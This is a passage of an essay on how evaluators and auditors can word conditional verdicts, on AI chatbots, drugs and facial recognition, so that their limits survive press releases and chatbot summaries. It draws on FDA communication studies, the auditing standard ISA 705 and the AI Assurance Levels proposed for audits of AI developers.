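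Doctors misread approval too. *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards* (Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 692 American physicians. About 73% wrongly believed that an approved drug is typically as effective as others for the same condition, and 70% wrongly believed that approval requires a result that is both statistically significant and clinically important. Only nine of the 675 who answered all three questions about approval got them all right.

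The same physicians each read one of four versions of a mock press release about a lung cancer drug. Of those who read only the facts, 61% agreed that there was strong evidence of benefit, compared with 48% of those who read a version that called the drug a breakthrough but warned that its effect on survival was unknown. But half of the doctors who read the warning still agreed that the drug improved survival, and the share willing to suggest the drug to a patient with late-stage cancer hardly changed, at 89% instead of 93%.

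That willingness may be reasonable, since a dying patient may have nothing better to try. Explanations seem to affect decisions more when readers have a good alternative. In a trial of 2,944 adults described in Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011), participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to reduce heart attacks and one shown only to lower cholesterol. The share choosing the first was 59% without an explanation and 71% when researchers explained that a change in a measurement such as cholesterol does not always help patients. A sentence explaining that it takes time to establish a new drug's safety raised the share choosing the older of two heartburn drugs from 34% to 53%. Advice to ask for the better-supported drug did no better than the explanations alone. An evaluator can therefore probably give the missing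 fact and leave out the advice.

### Saying what is unknown

A notice that approval is conditional may do little if it doesn't identify the missing evidence. In a 2024 survey of 1,597 cancer survivors, researchers showed participants a disclaimer from proposed legislation saying that a drug was conditionally approved for a limited population, lacked full approval, and could be withdrawn at short notice. After reading it, 52% still wrongly thought the drug had been extensively tested for safety and 56% for efficacy, according to Craven's *Study: Patients may not understand evidentiary differences for conditionally approved drugs* (2026). The survey had no comparison group, so the disclaimer may have helped somewhat.

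*Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, by Cherla, reports a 2025 survey of 1,105 American adults in which more specific statements made people less willing to take a drug. Participants read about a hypothetical lung cancer drug and said whether they would take it, then answered again after reading one of five short statements about the evidence. Overall, the share likely to take it fell from 67% to 57%. The largest fall, from 68% to 53%, was among participants told that the drug had only been shown to shrink tumors and that nobody knew whether it helped patients feel better or live longer.

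Every participant got a statement, so some of the change may have come from asking the question twice. Participants' certainty that the drug would work well fell only from 37% to 35%. But the differences between statements suggest that the content matters. The statement about tumors described what the trials had measured and named the outcome readers cared about that was still unknown.

The sentence "Nobody has tested this chatbot with children" would show a parent at the clinic what the evaluator doesn't know, whereas "conditionally accepted" would show patients only the verdict's status.

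### What language models leave out

Many readers now get a report's findings from a chatbot. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes, each of which could also happen to a safety verdict:

- A finding about a stated number or group becomes a claim about the whole category. "Seven of the volunteers had false alerts" becomes "false alerts are rare".
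- A past result becomes a present fact. "The software was equitable in the 2022 tests" becomes "the software is equitable".
- A description becomes a recommendation. "The chatbot met the target at one clinic" becomes "clinics should use the chatbot".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the researchers asked for summaries without inaccuracies, ChatGPT-4o's count rose to 80 and DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The Claude models generally stayed closest to the originals. For a set of full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those experts wrote for a medical journal's digest.

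The study counted any broadening as an error, even when the evidence might have supported it, and the models it tested are now old. Later results are mixed. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three newer but fairly small models on clinical notes containing uncertain diagnoses. Their summaries preserved the uncertainty in only 43–46% of cases, and the distortions almost always turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one. A more guarded prompt raised the figure to 56–63%. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models also rated sweeping scientific claims higher than laypeople or scientists did, so a model may fail to detect when a broad claim needs a limit.

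*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared expert summaries of a consensus statement on knee injuries with 300-word summaries by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. The result stated in the title is encouraging, but it comes from a single consensus statement, and each model produced only one summary per prompt.

A caveat may be more likely to survive if it is worded formally. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that models shortening transcripts of Japanese health videos tended to remove conversational hedges and keep formal ones. Verdicts are a different kind of text, so this is only a small reason to prefer "valid only for adults" to "we'd be a bit careful about children". Before publication, an evaluator can also ask several current chatbots to summarize the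 verdict in one sentence, and rewrite the verdict if the summaries omit its limits.

### How financial auditors word a conditional opinion

Financial auditors solved part of this problem by agreeing on a small number of opinions with fixed meanings. An unqualified opinion means that a company's accounts are fairly presented. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, an auditor who cannot give that opinion chooses among three others, depending on what went wrong and how much of the accounts it affects.

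| How far the problem could spread | The auditor found a serious error | The auditor could not get enough evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confined to part of the accounts | Qualified opinion | Qualified opinion |
| Throughout the accounts | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not fairly presented | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

The opinion comes first in the auditor's report, under a heading that names its type, and the reasons follow immediately. A qualified opinion uses "except for" in the sentence that gives the conclusion. The standard warns auditors against "subject to" because that phrase is not clear or forceful enough.

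"Acceptable with mitigations" has the same weakness as "subject to". It also differs from a qualified opinion in an important way. A qualified opinion means that most of the accounts are sound despite a problem in one part, whereas the clinic's evaluator found the chatbot unacceptable without the nurse's check. A closer equivalent would be:

> Not acceptable for questions about medication unless a nurse approves every answer.

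If someone cuts this sentence short, it becomes too cautious rather than too permissive. The hospital group won't like the full sentence, but it accurately states what the evaluator found.

Standard wording does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Dodd, Dopuch and colleagues, in a 1984 study in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, found little evidence that "subject to" opinions moved American share prices, perhaps because investors already knew about the companies' troubles. Two years later, Dopuch, Holthausen and Leftwich found that prices fell when the financial press reported such opinions. Journalists may have picked the worst cases, but the result also suggests that a qualification has more effect when someone draws readers' attention to it. Menon and Williams reported in *The Accounting Review* in 2010 that share prices fell after auditors expressed doubt that a company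 could stay in business.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission generally refuses a listed company's accounts if the auditor has expressed reservations about them, so the company has to fix the problem. No regulator enforces an AI evaluator's conditions in this way, but a hospital or insurer could do the same by accepting only verdicts whose conditions the deployer had met.

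### Assurance levels for AI audits

Readers of an audit opinion should be able to tell how thoroughly the auditor investigated, as well as what the auditor concluded. Readers of the Facebook assessment could easily have misjudged how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can cover | Status in January 2026 |
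| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
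| AAL-4 | Enough independent evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | The same full range | Not yet feasible |

A stated level would have helped readers of both corporate audits. HireVue's audit covered one assessment, so it could not have supported a claim about the company. Facebook's covered a company-wide program but relied heavily on management's description, so its breadth could have made it look more thorough than it was.

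Readers could also misread the levels, which grade the audit and not the model. An audit at AAL-2 can conclude that a model is dangerous. If a press release announced that a model had "achieved AAL-2", readers would take the level as praise for the model, the same mistake they make with "breakthrough". An auditor can reduce that risk by always giving the conclusion with the level, as in "AAL-2 audit: two of five safeguards failed". Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard report structure that gives the scope, the level, the conclusions and the reasoning, which would keep these together in the report but not necessarily in a headline.

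### The facial recognition finding, rewritten

The National Physical Laboratory tried to prevent misuse of its 2023 report on live facial recognition. On the page before the table of contents, it allows readers to reproduce extracts if they acknowledge the source and "the extract is not taken out of context". But the police mostly paraphrased the report, and a condition on extracts does not clearly cover paraphrase. The condition also doesn't specify which context matters or what the laboratory would do about a breach.

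The summary in Mansfield gives the software's version, the dates of the tests and the threshold, but on different pages. The sentence on false alerts calls them equitable at a threshold of 0.6 or higher and includes no version, watchlist length or date. It could have read:

> Until March 31, 2024, police may cite this test as finding no statistically significant ethnic difference in false alerts from NEC NeoFace V4 on live cameras, provided that the threshold is at least 0.60 and the watchlist has no more than 10,000 photographs. At 0.60, only seven people had false alerts (four Asian, three Black and none white), which is too few to rule out a large difference. We tested on five bright days, with crowds of up to about 38,000. We did not test older photographs or officers' ability to catch the software's mistakes. A new software version, a lower threshold or a longer watchlist needs a new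 finding.

The first sentence contains the scope, the limit and the expiry, and the second paragraph gives the fact most likely to change a reader's mind. The rewrite keeps the laboratory's conclusion about significance, although the seven cases make that conclusion doubtful.

Two of the limits, the expiry one year after publication and the cap of 10,000 on watchlists at 0.60, are not in the report. The one-year expiry is a judgment about how quickly police software and practice change. Ten thousand is the longer of the two watchlist lengths for which the report gives headline error rates. The laboratory might have been able to justify a higher cap, since its own test list was far longer.

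Under these limits, the finding would have expired by September 2024, after which the Met's watchlists averaged more than 15,000 people. When a Met official described the finding to the High Court in the case heard in January 2026, the claimants could have pointed out that it was nearly two years out of date and did not cover lists of that length. The laboratory could not have stopped the Met from using its cameras, but the Met would have needed newer evidence to support its claim about bias.

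A newspaper could still print only "no statistically significant ethnic difference", and if an issuer doesn't write a short version of its verdict, somebody with more to gain will. The laboratory should therefore also have supplied its own headline, such as "Facial recognition test finds too few errors to rule out ethnic bias".

### Which remedies to use

The first remedy should be for the evaluator to publish the verdict, because the other remedies work better when anyone can check the original. The evaluator can put the verdict's operative part on the web page where it keeps the verdict's current status, and the contract can require the hospital group to link to that page whenever it mentions the evaluation. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that how much an AI summary removes matters less than whether readers can recover it, and that AI literature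 tools should report both. A public page lets the clinic recover the verdict's conditions even if a chatbot drops them. Confidential security details can stay in a full report for the group's board.

A fixed short form is the next most useful, since most readers will never open the page. For the clinic it could be:

> Chatbot release 4.2 is not acceptable for questions about medication unless a nurse approves every answer. It was tested for adults writing in English. This verdict is valid only for this release, at one clinic, for 10,000 conversations or 12 months, whichever comes first.

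The contract can require the group to use the short form of the verdict in full or say nothing about the evaluation. The contract cannot bind journalists, but they often copy from press releases, and a short form leaves them less to cut.

The experiments give the most direct support to stating what the evaluator did not assess. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that researchers who surveyed physicians nationally suggested the FDA explain concisely why it authorized each drug and what remains unknown. The statement should list only things a reader would probably assume the evaluation covered, since an evaluator leaves almost everything unassessed. For example, HireVue's auditors could have listed facial analysis, and the clinic's evaluator should list children.

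A right to correct misquotation is weaker because it works only after people have read the wrong version. It is still worth having against the deployer, because a misquotation on its website may stay up for years. The clause should also cover omissions, or it would miss a case like HireVue's. For example, the group could have two working days to correct any description that leaves out the short form, after which the evaluator may publish a correction itself.

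### Unread caveats and unwilling clients

One objection is that readers ignore caveats. Cherla notes that the FDA has resisted adding information to its labels partly because it might overwhelm patients and doctors. The experiments don't rule this out, since the statements that worked were only a sentence or two long. The results support stating one limit prominently, or perhaps two, but give no reason to think that readers would absorb twenty. An evaluator with twenty reservations should put the one that would change the most decisions in the first sentence and leave the rest for the full report. If several would each change the decision, the system probably isn't ready for a favorable verdict.

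A harder objection is that strict wording will discourage companies from commissioning audits. Listed companies must have their accounts audited, but HireVue's audit was voluntary, and the company could have avoided Engler's criticism by not hiring an auditor. If every such audit produces a headline about what remains unproven, some companies will choose a more flattering evaluator or none at all, and nobody will find the faults an audit would have revealed.

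Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for favorable auditors. Until such terms exist, an evaluator can offer two services. A company that only wants to find and fix faults can buy a confidential review if it agrees never to mention the review in public. A company that wants to tell customers about an evaluation has to accept the short form. This keeps most of the safety benefit of private audits and drives away only clients who want to advertise a verdict without its conditions.
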